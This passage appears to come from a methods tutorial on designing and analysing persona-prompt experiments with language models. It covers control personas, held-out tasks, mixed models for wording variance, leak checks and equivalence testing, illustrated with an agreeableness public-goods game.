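The rewrite may well convey less of the trait, because cooperation is part of what psychologists mean by agreeableness. Suppose raters who know nothing about the game score the neutral persona 4 out of 7 for agreeableness, the rewrite 5 and the original 6. The rewrite raises the score above neutral by half as much as the original does. If contributions rise in proportion to the trait, a rewrite as agreeable as the original would have added 4 tokens, leaving 3 attributable to the wording.

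To check whether the effects add up, the researcher needs a persona without the trait that uses the telling words in innocent senses, such as: "You are a tall and left-handed person. You live in a housing cooperative, you contribute a column to a newsletter, and you sing in a group." If the effects add up, this persona should produce 10 + 5 = 15 tokens. If it produces 11, the words alone add 1 token, the trait alone adds 2, and the remaining 4 appear only when both are present. The control isn't perfect, since people who live in housing cooperatives may be keener on sharing than most.

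The share of the effect that survives also depends on the scale, because nobody can contribute more than 20 tokens. Contributions of 10, 12 and 17 tokens are 50, 60 and 85 percent of the maximum, or 0, 0.41 and 1.73 in log-odds. On the log-odds scale, only 23 percent of the effect survives.

### A label and two held-out tasks

Following Bose, the researcher runs every prompt in a blind version and a named version. The named version adds the sentence "This is a study of how agreeableness affects economic decisions." The added sentence doesn't mention contributing or the result the researcher expects.

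The model also does two held-out tasks, each in a new conversation. In one, a neighbour has borrowed a ladder and broken a rung. The repair costs $20, and the model decides how much of that to ask the neighbour to pay. An agreeable person should ask for less, so a model that merely tends to choose larger numbers won't appear agreeable. In the other task, the model has 20 flower pots and decides how many to plant with tulips instead of daffodils. Agreeableness shouldn't affect that choice.

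| Condition | Tokens, blind | Tokens, named | Ladder charge, blind | Pots with tulips, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral persona | 10 | 10 | $12 | 10.0 |
| Trait with telling words | 17 | 18 | $9 | 10.2 |
| Trait without telling words | 12 | 13 | $9 | 10.3 |
| Bare directive | 18 | 18 | $12 | 10.0 |

Both trait personas lower the ladder charge by $3, which suggests that they convey about the same amount of agreeableness and that the leaked wording matters mainly in the game whose action it describes. The directive doesn't change the charge, as expected of a narrow instruction. The rewritten persona's effect is 2 tokens without the label and 3 with it.

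Real results will rarely be this tidy, so the next table lists some other possible patterns. Unless otherwise noted, the comparison is between the persona written without telling words and the neutral persona.

| Result | Explanations that remain | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| More tokens in both versions, a lower ladder charge, no change in tulips | An inferred character, or a broad instruction to be agreeable | Train the trait into the model and test it without a persona |
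| More tokens only with the telling words | Leaked wording, or a rewrite that conveys too little of the trait | Compare raters' scores and ladder charges for the two personas |
| More tokens, no change in the ladder charge | Instruction-following in this game, or a trait effect too small for the ladder task to detect | Add similar tasks, and check that an order to be lenient lowers the charge |
| More tokens only in the named version | A demand effect | Use a label for a different study |
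| More tokens, a higher ladder charge and more tulips | A habit of choosing larger numbers | Ask how many tokens the model keeps |
| More tokens, a lower ladder charge and a different mix of flowers | An inferred character with other tastes, or loose word association | Prompts alone may not separate these |
| 20 tokens and a $0 charge in nearly every run | A caricature, or an accurate performance of an extreme description | Use milder descriptions and compare them with people who have similar scores |
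| 12 tokens with either persona, 10 without any persona | The presence of a persona | Test more neutral personas |
| More tokens with some wordings, fewer with others | Chance wording, or descriptions that convey different traits | Have raters score each wording |

The first row describes the best result this experiment can produce, and it still leaves two explanations.

### Many wordings of each prompt

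So far each condition has had only one prompt, and an odd phrase in that prompt could cause a difference between conditions. The researcher therefore writes many wordings of each prompt. The researcher also writes about a dozen versions of each task, such as a damaged bicycle or a stained coat instead of the ladder, because two or three tasks are too few to show how much effects vary between tasks.

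A mixed model can analyse these data. It combines fixed effects, which are the differences the researcher chose to study, with random effects, which describe variation among things that the researcher only sampled. For run *r* with wording *j* of condition *i* on version *t* of the shared-pot task, the model is

*yᵢⱼₜᵣ* = μ + βᵢ + *n*(λ + δᵢ) + *uᵢⱼ* + *vₜ* + *aᵢₜ* + *pᵢⱼₜ* + *eᵢⱼₜᵣ*.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
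|---|---|---|
| *yᵢⱼₜᵣ* | Tokens contributed in one run | 0 to 20 |
| μ | Average for the neutral persona in the blind version | 10 |
| βᵢ | Effect of condition *i* in the blind version | 7, 2 and 8 (0 for neutral) |
| *n* | Whether the prompt names the study | 1 if it does, 0 if not |
| λ | Effect of the label on the neutral persona | 0 |
| δᵢ | How much the label changes the effect of condition *i* | 1 for both trait personas, 0 for the directive |
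| *uᵢⱼ* | How far one wording lies from its condition's average | Standard deviation of 2 |
| *vₜ* | How much a version of the task raises or lowers contributions in every condition | Varies around 0 |
| *aᵢₜ* | How much a version of the task changes the result for one condition in particular | Varies around 0 |
| *pᵢⱼₜ* | How much a particular wording and version interact | Varies around 0 |
| *eᵢⱼₜᵣ* | Remaining variation between runs | Standard deviation of 4 |

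*Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015) uses "random intercept" for variation in average level, such as *vₜ*, and "random slope" for variation in the size of an effect, such as *aᵢₜ*. Researchers can analyse each held-out task with a separate copy of the model.

*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) points out that researchers often use a few photographs to represent a whole category of people but seldom account for the choice of photographs. Five descriptions of an agreeable person are likewise a sample of all the descriptions somebody could have written. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of AI benchmark questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It also demonstrates a generalised form of the mixed model, which suits outcomes such as right or wrong answers.

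### Why more runs of one prompt do not help

Suppose each condition has *K* wordings, *T* versions of the task and *R* runs of each combination. The standard error of the difference between two conditions, which measures how much that difference would vary between repeated experiments, is

SE = √(2[σᵤ²/*K* + σₐ²/*T* + σₚ²/(*KT*) + σₑ²/(*KTR*)]),

where each σ is the standard deviation of the matching term. The term *vₜ* drops out because every condition uses the same versions of the task.

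Adding runs shrinks only the last part. If the standard deviation between wordings is 2 tokens and the other parts are negligible, the standard error with *K* wordings is 2√(2/*K*), which is 1.26 tokens for 5 wordings and 0.52 for 30. The next table also includes the variation between runs, with 300 runs per condition.

| Wordings per condition | Runs per wording | Standard error | With unlimited runs |
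|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2.85 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 60 | 1.31 | 1.26 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

A researcher who ran one prompt per condition 1,000 times and treated the runs as independent would report a standard error of 4√(2/1000), or 0.18. That figure is correct for those two prompts but far too small for a claim about agreeable descriptions in general. Even with unlimited runs, five wordings would give the 2-token effect a 95 percent interval of about −0.5 to 4.5, which includes zero. Thirty wordings would narrow the interval to about 1 to 3.

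Noël found the same problem in scores for how well a model's activations reveal that it has recognised a test. With one wording, the reliability of comparisons between models was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test items would have raised it to only 0.021, while unlimited wordings would have raised it to 0.541.

Wording doesn't always matter this much. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a similar mixed model and divides each source of variance by the number of levels sampled. In a safety benchmark, wording on its own contributed less than 0.5 percent of the variance and the choice of judge model 43.8 percent. But those wordings were alternative instructions for the same job, whereas the wording of a persona is part of the treatment. A small pilot can show which source of variance is largest before the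 researcher runs the full experiment.

Messing also requires that all wordings in a sample measure the same thing, so prompts with and without telling words belong in separate conditions. Pooling them would make the model count leakage as random variation between wordings. The wordings should also come from several writers working from a definition of agreeableness, because thirty light edits of one sentence would make *uᵢⱼ* look smaller than it is.

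*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that with only one output per prompt, random variation between outputs can look like an effect of the prompt. Running each wording a few times is enough to separate the two.

In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) argues that researchers should choose materials that rule out rival explanations and plot the result for each material, rather than emphasize averages and large samples of materials. He says five to ten materials can be plenty. In a study of when people think it is acceptable to reveal a secret, nearly half of the 20 scenarios showed no effect of whether the secret act was intentional. The largest effect came from a scenario about self-harm, where participants may have wanted to help the person rather than punish him.

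An average of 12 tokens could likewise come from eight wordings at 10 tokens and two at 20. The mixed model's average would not show this split, so the researcher should plot every wording and reread the two at 20, which may contain a clue that the others lack. The experiment also needs many wordings, because five to ten are too few to estimate a 2-token effect precisely when wordings vary by 2 tokens.

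### Guessing from the persona alone

A human reader or a second model can look for clues that the researcher missed. The reader sees an agreeable persona, a neutral persona, and the options "keep" and "contribute", but not the rules of the game. The reader then guesses which persona the experimenter expects to contribute more. If readers were right for 99 percent of pairs with the telling words and 75 percent of pairs without them, some clues would remain after the words were removed, because random guesses would be right only half the time. A leak scan like the one in *AgentPersonaBench* looks for revealing words and labels in the task. This check can also catch a phrase in the persona that only implies the action.

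A score of 75 percent doesn't prove leakage, however. Warm people may really contribute more, so a reader could correctly infer the answer from the trait itself. If the researcher kept deleting phrases until readers guessed no better than chance, there might be no agreeableness left to test.

Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, recognised this limit in a similar check that he called a non-experiment. People heard an explanation of the procedure and responded as if they had gone through it. If their responses matched those of real subjects, Orne concluded only that the real subjects could have guessed what the experimenter expected, not that guessing had caused their behaviour. He was more comfortable with results that people in the non-experiment failed to predict.

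By that standard, the best evidence would be a persona effect that matches how agreeable people really behave but that readers don't expect. The readers have to be at least as capable as the model under test, because weak readers could miss an obvious hint.

When readers correctly guess the choice from the persona, a simple program can help explain how. The program measures only how close the persona's words are in meaning to "keep" and "contribute", and uses no information about how warm people treat others. If it predicts the choice as well as the readers do, the vocabulary alone is enough to reveal the answer. If only the readers succeed, they are probably inferring the choice from the character. Noël used a comparable check on prompts that models were supposed to recognise as tests. A classifier given only which words each prompt contained scored 0.993 at telling these prompts from ordinary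 requests, where guessing would score 0.5. A high score on those prompts was therefore weak evidence that a model recognised the test.

### Showing that an effect is absent

The experiment predicts no effect on the flower pots. Psychologists often rest such a claim on a non-significant result, as Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found in almost all of the 108 articles in one journal that used the words "no effect". He recommends two tests against a bound Δ, the smallest effect that would matter. If *d* is the observed difference, they are

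*t*₁ = (*d* + Δ)/SE and *t*₂ = (*d* − Δ)/SE.

The researcher can claim equivalence if *t*₁ is far enough above zero to rule out an effect of −Δ or lower, and *t*₂ is far enough below zero to rule out an effect of Δ or higher. At the usual 5 percent level for each test, both conditions hold exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

Suppose the bound is one flower pot, and wordings vary by 2 pots, as they do by 2 tokens in the game. With 30 wordings, the observed difference of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.52, so *t*₁ is 2.5 and *t*₂ is −1.4. The second test fails because *t*₁ must be above about 1.7 and *t*₂ below about −1.7. The 90 percent interval, from −0.6 to 1.2, includes both zero and the bound. Lakens calls such a result undetermined.

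If each wording's average counts as one observation, the bound is half a standard deviation. According to his table, an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence at that bound requires 70 observations per group if the true effect is zero. With 70 wordings, the same difference of 0.3 would have an interval of about −0.3 to 0.9, which lies within the bounds. The experiment would take 40,320 runs (four conditions, two labels, three tasks, 12 versions of each task, 70 wordings and two runs of each combination), slightly fewer than the number of trials Bose released.

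An average effect close to zero can result from large effects in opposite directions. Simonsohn reanalysed an experiment in which students chose partners from photographs. Black partners were chosen 23 percent of the time in expansive poses and 22 percent in constrictive poses, but the pose changed the rate for individual partners by an average of 12.7 percentage points. Plotting the flower-pot result for every wording would reveal a similar problem.

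Researchers should justify the bound and set it before seeing the results. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* explains several ways to choose one. Where neither theory nor practice supplies a bound, Lakens suggests the smallest effect the study has enough data to detect. That is a poor guide for language models, because a researcher can make the bound almost as small as they like by adding more runs. It would be better to base the bound on the consequences of a changed choice or on the size of the effect in people.

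Before collecting data, the researcher should record the bound, all the wordings, the model version, the treatment of refusals and these predictions:

- Both trait personas raise contributions above the neutral persona's in the blind version.
- Both trait personas lower the ladder charge, and the directive doesn't.
- No condition changes the number of tulips by more than one pot.
- Naming the study changes each trait persona's effect by no more than one token.

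Noël wrote down two predictions before reading the data they concerned. One held, but the prediction that a difference in prompt format would matter more for larger models did not.
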